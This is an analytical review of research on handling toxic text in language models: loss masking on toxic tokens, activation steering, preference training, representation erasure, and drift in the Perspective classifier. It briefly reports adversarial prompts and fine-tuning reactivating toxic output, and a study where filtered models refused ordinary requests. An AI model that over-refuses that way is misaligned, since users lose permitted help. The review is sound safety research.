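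Longpre and colleagues conclude that during pretraining, developers should prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text, and then reduce its toxic output with instruction tuning or steering. For models that will work on toxic material, they recommend removing the least toxic documents. This approach leads to more toxic output at first, and its success depends on how well the later methods work.

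### Masking the loss on toxic text

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), which leaves toxic tokens in the training text but changes the loss on them. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict each token and then reads it as context for predicting later tokens. SLUNG separates these two uses, so developers may be able to keep toxic text in the data without training the model to write it.

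A classifier first labels each token as high-risk (hᵢ = 1) or low-risk (hᵢ = 0). With p(xᵢ) as the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it, the loss for a document is:

Loss = −Σᵢ [hᵢ · f(xᵢ) + (1 − hᵢ) · log p(xᵢ)]

Low-risk tokens keep the usual loss. For high-risk tokens there are two versions:

- Masked: f(xᵢ) = 0
- Unlikelihood: f(xᵢ) = log(1 − p(xᵢ))

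Suppose the model gives an insulting token a probability of 0.2. The ordinary loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, and training reduces it by making the token more likely. The masked loss is zero at any probability, so it does not directly change how likely the token is. The unlikelihood loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22, and training reduces it by making the token less likely.

The model can still learn to represent the insult as abusive from the loss on the harmless text that follows it. For example, if the next sentence is "A moderator has removed this comment", the model will predict it more easily when its activations encode that the previous sentence was abusive.

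Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights whose developers had heavily filtered its training data for toxicity. They started from a checkpoint saved near the end of pretraining and repeated training on the last 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed the original toxicity filter. A sentence-level classifier rated 97 million of the 212 million injected tokens as non-toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. The definitely toxic tokens made up less than 1% of the 4 billion.

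The researchers compared five versions. They trained each of the four new ones three times, using different Reddit documents in a different order each time. The last column shows *perplexity* on unseen non-toxic Reddit text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

| Version | Non-toxic Reddit sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
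| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

The unlikelihood version penalized only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalizing the doubtful ones slightly damaged the model. It still predicted harmless Reddit text less well than the other new versions did. A false positive matters more with unlikelihood training than with masking, because the model learns to avoid a harmless word instead of just missing a chance to learn it. On ordinary text from OLMo's own corpus, the perplexities of all four new versions were within 0.01 of each other.

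To measure how much toxic text each model produced, the researchers had it continue 2,000 RTP prompts and scored the results with Perspective. They always took the most likely next token, so the score reflects only one continuation per prompt. It misses the rare toxic continuations that count toward Longpre and colleagues' toxicity probability.

To measure recognition, they fitted linear probes to the last layer's activations on 8,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. They calculated AUROC on another 2,000 comments, also evenly divided, and averaged the scores of three probes per model.

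The toxic baseline generated significantly more toxic text than any other version. The original OLMo generated the least, but its probes were the worst at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. Both SLUNG versions had better probe scores than the toxic baseline and generated much less toxic text. Instruction tuning on 150,000 examples improved all the probe scores, and the SLUNG versions still best combined recognizing toxic text with generating little of it. A smaller experiment, with one run per setting, increased the injected Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens out of 1 billion. Recognition kept improving for both the toxic baseline and the masked version, but toxic generation rose much less with masking.

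### What the non-toxic Reddit baseline rules out

Reddit comments resemble the news-site comments in Civil Comments more than ordinary web pages do, so a model might do better on the probe test simply because it was trained on more informal argument. The low-risk baseline, which was trained on the harmless sentences from the same Reddit documents, controls for this. Its perplexity on Reddit text improved almost as much as the masked version's, but its recognition of toxicity didn't improve, so familiarity with Reddit's style is not enough to explain the gain. Longpre and colleagues had no comparable control for the fiction and other material that their filter removed.

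The baseline doesn't rule out other explanations. It was trained on less than half as much Reddit text as the other versions, in documents with sentences missing. More importantly, its training text lacked the slurs and swear words in the removed sentences. OLMo's earlier training data probably contained few of these words, and learning what they mean would make toxic text easier for a probe to detect. The improvement might be limited to abuse that uses those words. A better control would include the same words in harmless uses, such as people quoting an insult or reclaiming a slur.

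Surprisingly, SLUNG also outperformed the toxic baseline on recognition, though both were trained on the same text. The training objective may partly explain this. As Wang and colleagues point out, masking shapes the model's representations of toxic words only to help it predict harmless ones. But SLUNG also used labels from a toxicity classifier, which the toxic baseline did not have. The unlikelihood loss in particular rewards a model for anticipating where a flagged word would come, so some information from the labels can reach the activations that the probe reads. Masking passes on less of this information, because the model gets no training signal at the flagged positions. Masking random tokens in the same documents would show how much the labels matter.

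A second experiment by Wang and colleagues used no toxicity scores. They trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. After ordinary training, 34.3% of the model's answers contained an author's name and 28.2% were fully correct. With masking, 4.1% contained a name and 20.8% were correct. With the unlikelihood version, 1.5% contained a name and 22.3% were correct. OLMo without this training answered 3.5% correctly. Masking suppressed the names and preserved most of the knowledge, but the model gave fewer correct answers than after ordinary training. No such drop appeared in the toxicity experiment, where the masked tokens coincided with the property the probe had to detect.

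Other work supports the premise that a model learns from tokens it never has to predict. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with plausible but wrong words. Masking the loss on those words repaired none of the damage to the model's predictions, because the model still read them as context. Marking the same words as unreliable in the input repaired about 40%. But this also means a model may learn more from masked toxic text than its developer intended.

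*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the mask to a made-up marker word, which the model reads but never learns to write. After further training on risky advice, the masked model behaved much more safely than an otherwise identical model without the mask, but the reason is still unclear.

### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting a toxic document keeps some of its content without its wording. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, instructed a language model to rephrase hateful statements from DynaHate. As it wrote, they lowered the scores of the tokens most favoured by a second, smaller model trained on the toxic originals. They generated several versions of each statement and kept the one that best combined a low toxicity score from Detoxify with similarity in meaning to the original.

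They then trained four existing models on the rewritten statements. For GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts fell from 0.42 to 0.18, and the expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20. These scores also came from Detoxify, so they partly measure how well the models imitate text that had already passed a Detoxify check. The study measured language modelling and general knowledge, but not recognition. It also does not test the effect of leaving toxic text out of pretraining, because all four models had already been pretrained on ordinary corpora.

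### Recognition after fine-tuning and in frozen activations

Longpre and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found better recognition in models that had read more toxic text, but they measured different things.

Further training on a labelled task, or *fine-tuning*, changes the weights of the whole model. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, enough to go through all of ToxiGen more than four times. The resulting AUROC depends on both pretraining and fine-tuning, and with so many labels a model can make up for much of what it missed in pretraining. This may be why filtering made so little difference on ToxiGen, where one generator produced both the training and the test statements. The filtered models fell further behind on DynaHate, whose statements were harder to learn from examples because their writers were trying to defeat a classifier.

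A model can learn during fine-tuning what it missed in pretraining, so a high score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that it had the information beforehand. A probe leaves far less room for such learning, which makes it better evidence of what pretraining contributed. But Wang and colleagues probed only the last layer, which feeds directly into the prediction of the next token. Information from earlier layers may have faded by then, so a low probe score doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

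The fine-tuned score is the relevant one for a company building a moderation classifier, because the company would also fine-tune its model. The results suggest that moderate filtering would do little harm to its classifier, except perhaps on abuse that users deliberately disguise. A chatbot developer instead needs to know whether the model will detect abusive messages and respond sensibly. The probe score is a closer measure of this, because developers don't train a chatbot separately on each dataset of insults.

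A model may not use the information a probe finds, so a more direct test is to ask the model whether a text is toxic. Li and colleagues did this with ToxiGen, showing their models four worked examples and then asking for a yes or no answer. The models' scores across a range of tests that included this one stayed broadly the same as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose. Longpre and colleagues suspected that their results would carry over to prompting but didn't test this.

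The two training studies also cover different kinds of toxicity. Civil Comments and Perspective follow the same Jigsaw guidelines, so SLUNG's results for both recognition and production depend on one company's definition. They don't show whether the method helps with the veiled hostility in ToxiGen. Longpre and colleagues did test their filtered models on ToxiGen, and found almost no loss from filtering. Fitting probes to those models, using ToxiGen's statements as well as news comments, would show whether they already represented veiled hostility before fine-tuning or learned it during fine-tuning.

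## Training on toxic text and then steering the model

The filtering and masking experiments measured how well models recognize toxic text and how much of it they produce, while Li and colleagues studied how to control that output. They cited earlier evidence that post-training bypasses a model's mechanism for producing toxic text without removing it. They reasoned that if post-training can't remove the mechanism, developers might do better to give the model a clear internal representation of toxicity during pretraining and then steer its activations away from that representation.

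### Entanglement in a toy model

A network usually has to represent more features (properties of its input) than its activations have dimensions. If each feature has its own direction, the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this crowding *superposition*. Li and colleagues measure how much it affects feature i with a quantity they call entanglement:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j

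Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, so vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that lies on the same line as another. Three features spaced evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move towards each other until they almost coincide, the third can be nearly at right angles to both, and its entanglement then falls towards 0 while theirs rises towards 1.

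Entanglement matters for steering because a shift along one direction also moves the activations along any direction that overlaps with it. Adding αv₁ moves them by α(v₁ · v₂) along v₂. If the cosine between the toxicity direction and the direction for an unrelated feature, such as a preference for short sentences, is 0.8, a shift of 5 units away from toxicity also moves the activations 4 units along the unrelated direction. With a cosine of 0.1, they move half a unit. A less entangled toxicity direction should therefore allow stronger steering with less damage.

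To test whether more data reduces entanglement, Li and colleagues trained tiny four-layer models with four-dimensional activations. The training text came from three artificial sources, each cycling through the same four symbols in its own pattern, which gave 12 features. The highest entanglement among N directions in M dimensions must be at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), or 0.43 for these models. The researchers made one source rarer than the others and trained each mixture ten times with different random seeds. The common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. The rare source's features were more entangled at first, but their entanglement dropped sharply toward that of the common features as the source supplied more of the data.

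The analogy with toxicity is loose because the patterns in the toy model were unrelated to one another, whereas toxic text tends to contain anger, profanity and mentions of particular groups. Training on more toxic posts could strengthen those associations as easily as weaken them.

### Adding 4chan posts to C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B from scratch on C4, which they treated as clean, plus posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which they treated as toxic. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two models with different seeds on each of the six mixtures.

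Every model saw the same amount of C4, so none did worse because it saw less clean text. But the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, since the total rose 28%, from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. Li and colleagues checked whether this affected general knowledge by comparing models at equal numbers of training tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text and at most 32.8% with it. They report no comparison at equal token counts for steering. They also did not train a model on harmless forum posts, the control the SLUNG study used to separate toxicity from informal style.

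The average score on eight other general benchmarks stayed at 0.51 or 0.52 for every training mixture. However, the models' accuracy when asked whether ToxiGen statements were toxic rose consistently with the proportion of 4chan text.

The experiment does not directly test filtering, because it adds 10% from a single extreme board. In an unfiltered web corpus, toxic text is rarer and comes from many kinds of websites.

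### Probes on each attention head

Li and colleagues then compared the probes of the 25% model with those of the clean model. The average accuracy over the 384 heads was higher in the 25% model (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002). They don't give the unit, but it must be percentage points, because accuracies between 0 and 1 can't differ by 1.18. The probes' test set had 1,792 texts, so the 25% model's probes correctly classified about 12 to 21 more texts per head on average.

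The paper also doesn't name the statistical test or say what counted as an observation. The interval and the p-value are hard to reconcile. In an ordinary test with hundreds of observations, an interval that narrow implies a difference about seven times its standard error, which would give a p-value far below 0.0002. A test that shuffles the data 5,000 times can't return a p-value lower than 0.0002, so the reported figure may come from a test of that kind.

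If the observations were the 384 heads, they weren't independent, because all the heads in a model come from the same training run and all the probes were tested on the same texts. A single probe that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about one percentage point on 1,792 texts, which is as large as the reported gain, and averaging over heads removes only part of this error. The interval may show that these two models differ, but the strength of the evidence that 4chan text generally causes such a difference depends on the number of training runs, and there were only two per mixture.

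The distribution of probe accuracies across heads matters more for steering than the average, because the intervention changes only the heads with the most accurate probes. The 25% model had more heads with unusually accurate probes than the clean model did, but the main steering results come from the 10% model, which this comparison did not include.

The researchers also fitted probes to comments from Jigsaw's public competition and found the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 25% model. The second list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", so the direction may partly track which groups a text mentions.

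Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity becomes less entangled with other features as the proportion of toxic training data rises. In the OLMo models, however, they measured probe accuracy, not entanglement. A probe can be accurate even when the direction it uses overlaps heavily with other features, and its accuracy may reflect wording more than meaning.

### Inference-time intervention, step by step

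ITI uses the probes to decide where to intervene:

1. Fit a probe to each head's activations.
2. Rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes on held-out texts and keep the best 30.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction from toxic to harmless text. One common choice is the average activation on harmless texts minus the average on toxic ones.
4. Shift the activations of those 30 heads along their directions at every token the model generates.

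*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard shift as α · σ · v, where v is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength. If v has length 1 and σ is 0.5, a strength of 4 moves the head's activations by 2 units, or four standard deviations. If Li and colleagues scaled their shifts the same way, even their weakest setting pushed the heads' activations well outside their usual range, which would help explain why strong steering damages the model.

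They don't say which dataset supplied the steering directions. ToxiGen is the most likely, because they used it for the probes on individual heads, but it is also one of their two tests of toxic output. If they drew the 3,000 test prompts at random from the whole dataset, only about 98 would also be among the probe texts. The others would still share their style and target groups with the texts that defined the directions. If ToxiGen was the source, RTP is therefore the better test of whether steering works on unfamiliar text.

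Other steering studies differ in the data they use to build their directions. *Steering by Influence* takes its directions from Jigsaw comments and tests them on RTP. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) builds its toxicity directions from RTP prompts, contrasting those that score at most 0.1 with those that score at least 0.8.

### Steering, prompting and further training

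Li and colleagues compared steering with three other ways to reduce toxic output. For prompting, they put an instruction to be respectful and unbiased before the text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trained the models further on examples of good answers. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trained them on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

The table gives Perspective scores from 0 to 100, where lower is less toxic, and the cross-entropy loss on a sample of OpenWebText.

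| Method | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Steering, strength 4 | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Steering, strength 8 | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Steering, strength 12 | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
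| SFT | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without intervention, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean model on both benchmarks. After every intervention in the table, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment, though at strength 8 on RTP its loss was much higher. Under strong steering, the 10% model produced harmful text in response to adversarial prompts 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model.

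On ToxiGen, steered models became less toxic as the proportion of 4chan text rose to 10% and more toxic beyond that, though they remained less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues therefore chose the 10% model for their main comparison. For SFT and DPO, ToxiGen scores were lowest at 15% (37.45 and 26.88, respectively), and RTP scores were lowest at 10%. The researchers advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment, since the models and datasets in the study were small.

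The paper also compares its approach with MEDA and INST, which attach toxicity labels to sentences in the training data and then prompt the model with a non-toxic label. On ToxiGen, MEDA scored 22.02 and INST 18.99, compared with 41.40 for the clean model. On RTP, they scored 28.32 and 30.09, barely better than the clean model. ToxiGen scores may be easier to lower than RTP scores.

Li and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that the 10% model with the weakest steering beats every baseline while keeping the lowest loss. That model has a lower ToxiGen score than any clean-data baseline, but the clean model has a lower RTP score with strong steering (13.33 against 20.09) and a lower loss with weak steering (2.63 against 2.65).

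### Comparison at equal cost

Steering at the same strength raised the loss more for the 10% model than for the clean model. A strength of 8 raised it by 0.23 for the 10% model and 0.12 for the clean model, and a strength of 12 raised it by 0.61 and 0.28. At the highest strength, the 10% model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, up from about 14 before steering. Comparing the models at the same strength therefore favours the 10% model, because steering changed it more.

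Comparing the models at the same loss avoids this problem. The figures below come from the steering results above. Where a model has no measured result at a given loss, we estimate the figure by linear interpolation between its two nearest results and mark it with an asterisk.

| Loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5* | 16.3 | 23.8* | 20.1 |
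| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4* | 20.4 | 18.1* |
| 2.85 | 21.4* | 8.2 | 14.7* | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8* | 13.3 | 13.7* |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model has a much lower toxicity score than the clean model at every level of loss. In one comparison it was better on both measures, scoring 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scored 28.31 at a loss of 2.72. On RTP, the 10% model leads by about 4 points with weak steering, but the lead disappears with stronger steering. The clean model's 13.33 at a loss of 2.88 is slightly better than the 10% model's 14.28 at 2.85, but two training runs per mixture are too few to establish a difference that small.

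Comparing the models at an equal rise in loss, instead of an equal loss, gives much the same picture. It also shows why "easier to steer" is ambiguous. Weak steering raised the loss of both models by 0.03, and the RTP score fell by 26 points for the 10% model and by 6 for the clean one. But the 10% model started 15 points higher, so more than half of its fall only undid toxicity that the 4chan text had added. A developer choosing between the two models would care about their final scores, which were 20.1 for the 10% model and 24.8 for the clean one.

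The damage from steering also counts against the proposed explanation. If toxicity were less entangled with other features in the 10% model, steering of a given strength should have damaged it less, but strengths of 8 and 12 damaged it about twice as much. The scaling of the shifts could explain this, since the same α would produce a larger shift if training on 4chan text made activations vary more along the toxicity direction. Scaling could also explain the turning point at 10%, because the comparison behind it used fixed strengths.

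The results on ToxiGen and RTP may differ because the directions probably came from ToxiGen. They may also differ because the board's posts contain much more hostility towards ethnic and religious groups, ToxiGen's main subject, than the general profanity common in RTP. Fitting new directions to Jigsaw comments and repeating both tests would help separate these explanations.

On RTP, the strongest evidence comes from prompting and DPO rather than steering. With the instruction in the prompt, both models had a loss of 2.62, and the 10% model scored 24.84 against the clean model's 31.00. DPO produced a larger gap, 13.02 against 29.67, for an extra loss of only 0.02. It also gave the 10% model a lower RTP score than steering at strength 8 did, with much less added loss. Neither method uses probes or steering directions, so a bias towards ToxiGen in the directions can't explain these results.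 Oddly, though, DPO cut the 10% model's RTP score by 33 points but hardly changed the clean model's, and this result deserves replication before anyone relies on it.

The claim of better control is therefore well supported for ToxiGen. For RTP, it holds under prompting and DPO, but under steering, the study's main method, it holds only at low strengths.

### What a low toxicity score leaves open

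A steered model can get a low toxicity score because it has stopped writing sensible text. Wang, Chen and colleagues recorded several cases. When they steered 18 heads of Mistral-7B at a strength of 5, its average toxicity on ParaDetox prompts fell from 0.310 to 0.046, but its perplexity rose from about 9 to 72, and GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of its output at 0.30 out of 2. Steering 72 heads of LLaMA-3-8B at a strength of 10 lowered its toxicity to 0.011 and its fluency to 0.45. These were the lowest toxicity scores in that set of tests, and both came from largely incoherent text.

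Some of the low toxicity scores at strength 12 could come from broken text. Li and colleagues guard against this with the loss on OpenWebText, but that measures how well the steered model predicts human-written text, not whether its own continuations make sense. They report no fluency ratings.

Fluent text can also score well by evading the subject or by expressing the same hostility politely. In an example from Wang, Chen and colleagues, the unsteered output contains "nobody likes you", while the steered output contains a statement that the person's actions "are pushing people away". The steered version is more civil and no longer an insult, but its message is similar.

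Whether an intervention seems to work can depend on the scorer. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) used both a language model and a purpose-built classifier to judge the same steered output. With one steering method on Llama-3.2-3B, the share of continuations judged toxic fell from 21.9% to 10.0% with the classifier, but only from 26.8% to 25.7% with the language model. Li and colleagues used only one scorer, Perspective.

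The risk that a lower toxicity score doesn't mean less abusive text is greatest when a method works directly on the score. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, make small random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt's tokens, observe how each change affects the toxicity score of the model's continuation, and then adjust those numbers to lower the score. Because the procedure stops once the score falls below 0.5, a low score partly reflects the stopping rule, and only evaluation by another scorer or human readers can show whether the text has become less abusive.

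Another limit is the small size of the models Li and colleagues used. They had about 1 billion weights and did little better than guessing on MMLU, so they are far from the systems that companies deployed in 2026. Steering may not carry over even to moderately larger models. When Wang, Chen and colleagues applied ITI to Vicuna-13B at four settings, its average toxicity ranged from 0.204 to 0.215, compared with 0.213 without steering. The intervention had hardly any effect, although they present the result as confirmation that their approach generalizes to larger models.

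### Better choices of heads and directions

Standard ITI intervenes on the heads with the most accurate probes, although the model may make little use of what those probes detect. *CausalDetox* instead selects heads by an estimate of the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS). For a feature Z and a label Y, PNS is the probability that Y would be toxic if Z were present and not toxic if Z were absent.

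Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They fit a linear formula that predicts whether a text is toxic from a head's activations and a 32-number summary of what all the heads have in common, such as the text's topic and style. A head ranks highly if its activations contribute a lot to the prediction after adjusting for the part connected to this shared context. The method is closer to a probe than the word "causal" suggests, because it ranks heads using labelled texts, not the effects of changing each head. The researchers do not claim full causal identification.

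The steering directions come from matched pairs of toxic and polite texts. Another language model wrote a toxic and a polite paraphrase of each statement from ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, a collection of veiled hate speech. ParaDetox supplied pairs in which people had written the polite version. Since both texts in a pair have the same subject, the difference between their activations should reflect the subject less and the toxicity more.

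Wang, Chen and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on all three datasets, and in all 12 combinations the PNS heads gave a lower average Detoxify score than the heads with the most accurate probes. The largest gap was 0.053, and many were smaller than the variation between the two halves of the data, so the consistency is more convincing than any single result. For LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen, PNS heads gave both lower toxicity than standard ITI (0.183 versus 0.208) and lower perplexity (13.0 versus 19.4). Steering LLaMA-3-8B with 18 heads at a strength of 5 lowered its accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 51.4% to 48.4%.

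They then compared the automatic scores with human ratings. Two annotators judged 60 outputs from LLaMA-3-8B without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.240 | 1.89 |
| Standard ITI | 0.203 | 1.75 |
| PNS heads | 0.184 | 1.79 |

The human ratings fell by 15% with standard ITI and 23% with PNS heads. Detoxify's average over the three datasets fell by 20% and 26% respectively, so people and the classifier roughly agreed. Few detoxification studies include such a check, but the sample is tiny. If each method had 60 outputs, the gap between no steering and PNS heads is about three texts, and the gap between the two steering methods is about one. The average human ratings also aren't multiples of 1/120, as they would be if each of the 60 texts had two yes-or-no ratings, so some ratings may be missing. The experiment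 supports the claim that steering made the output somewhat less toxic to human readers, but it doesn't show which way of choosing heads is better.

Researchers can also change how much each example contributes to the direction. An ordinary average weights every toxic comment equally, including weak examples and those dominated by a few unusual words. Dixon and colleagues instead weighted comments by *influence*, an estimate of how much extra training on a comment would raise the model's preference for toxic completions over harmless ones. This method gives less weight to comments that would also disturb the model's other predictions. They computed the directions from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments.

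With a steering method called LinEAS, this weighting roughly halved the share of Llama-3.2-3B's continuations that the language-model judge labeled toxic in the main toxicity test, from 10.1% to 5.2%. MMLU accuracy stayed at 55.4%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell slightly. The gain was smaller on RTP prompts, where the toxic share fell from 4.7% to 3.9%. With another method, the same weighting reduced MMLU accuracy to 27.6%, close to guessing, compared with 51.7% for the unweighted version. Dixon and colleagues leave a comparison of methods at equal capability for future work.

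These results make it harder to compare models trained on different data. If better examples can halve the toxicity of one fixed model with no added downside, the 10% model may have steered well on ToxiGen partly because the labelled examples produced a better direction for it. The clean model might have steered as well with different examples. Attributing the difference to pretraining would require finding the best available direction for each model separately.

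### Erasing the representation

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) tries to make toxic and harmless text indistinguishable inside the model. This is nearly the opposite of Li and colleagues' approach, which aims to make toxicity easy to locate there. Both papers start from evidence that methods such as DPO leave toxic directions in the activations, which later training or hostile prompts can reactivate.

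The REPO method needs a toxic and a harmless continuation for each prompt. A small classifier learns to predict from the language model's activations at each token whether the continuation is toxic or harmless. At the same time, training adjusts the language model to make the classifier fail. A second objective keeps the model's predictions on harmless continuations close to the original model's, because a model that had lost all its knowledge would also make the classifier fail.

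On Gemma 2B, REPO lowered the average Perspective score on RTP from 0.486 to 0.215, and DPO lowered it to 0.244. MMLU accuracy was 42.2% with either method and 41.8% for the original model. Further training on ten toxic examples raised the Perspective score to 0.257 for the REPO model and 0.304 for the DPO model. The two methods differed more on GPT-2 Medium, where adversarial prompts raised the REPO model's score only from 0.206 to 0.208 but raised the DPO model's from 0.224 to 0.660, which was higher than the original model's score.

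REPO's classifier had two layers, so it could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. On the smallest GPT-2 model, a version with a one-layer classifier reduced the RTP score from 0.512 to 0.240, and the two-layer version reduced it to 0.191. Some of the information behind toxic output therefore seems to lie outside the single direction that ITI uses.

These results weaken one premise of Li and colleagues' argument that developers should strengthen the representation of toxicity, namely that later training can't remove it. But removing it may have a drawback that the usual measures don't detect. The smallest GPT-2's perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18 to 71, while its perplexity on ordinary text barely changed. A model that no longer distinguishes toxic from harmless text internally might be safer as a writing assistant but useless for moderation. The main experiments measured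 toxic output, general ability and resistance to attack, but not whether the model could still recognize toxic text.

### Replies and related tests

Later work has mostly discussed Li and colleagues' idea without repeating their training runs. *Deep Ignorance* links it to a similar suggestion by another group, which found that harmful training data sometimes made models safer and speculated that a model may need to understand a behaviour to resist it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also cites the study but focuses on the timing of interventions.

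The most relevant counter-evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who tested whether models can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of their training data. When the filter removed whole documents, models learned the refusals poorly and tended to refuse ordinary requests as well. Models trained with only the individual tokens on the subject removed learned the refusals at least as well as unfiltered models. They were also only slightly worse than unfiltered models at recognizing the subject, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

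Refusing medical questions is a different task from avoiding insults, but the result shows that a model doesn't always need to train on unwanted text to be controllable later. It also suggests comparing the 10% model with one trained on the same 4chan posts with only the toxic words removed, which Li and colleagues did not do. If the second model were as easy to steer, the benefit would come from the rest of the forum text rather than the toxic words.

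## Rescoring the same text: classifier drift and the closure of Perspective

Most measurements of toxic output in the training and steering studies are Perspective scores, which depend on the date of the request as well as on the text. Jigsaw retrains the classifier from time to time to correct mistakes and keep up with new slurs. The same sentence can get different scores before and after an update, and researchers can't request the earlier version. This *classifier drift* can change a published result even when the text and the language model stay the same.

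*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured drift by sending old texts back to Perspective. Jigsaw announces some updates in an online group but warns that it can't announce them all. The researchers found no announcement explaining the largest changes.

### RealToxicityPrompts in 2020 and 2023

Gehman and colleagues obtained their scores before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences in February 2023.

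| | 2020 scores | 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of human-written continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences from 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| Full sentences from 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| Full sentences from 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

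The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall, which doesn't match their own counts.

Many of the changes look like corrections. The opening "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The prompts that rose most contained obscene compounds and unusual spellings that the older version had missed. A redesign may be responsible, since Dan and colleagues describe a newer version of Perspective, introduced in a 2022 paper, that reads text character by character. But prompts containing "black", "white" or "sex" also often became non-toxic, and nobody has checked against human labels how many of the 10,000 changes were right. Even if every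 change was an improvement, scores from 2020 and 2023 cannot be compared directly because they are on different scales.

Scores for threats and severe toxicity drifted more than the main toxicity score. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the drift using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.189 for threats, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.097 for toxicity.

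### A leaderboard with scores from different dates

HELM, a public leaderboard launched in November 2022, compared 37 language models and included a test on 1,000 RTP prompts. It scored each model's continuations once, when the model joined, so models that joined at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank on that metric. Expected maximum toxicity changed for 18 models, and 21 changed rank. More models changed rank than score because a model's rank also depends on other models' scores.

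The table shows five of the models that moved. The toxic fractions are for toxic prompts, and rank 1 is the least toxic.

| Model | Published toxic fraction | Continuations rescored | Continuations and prompts rescored | Rank before and after rescoring the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 12.8% | 35 → 23 |
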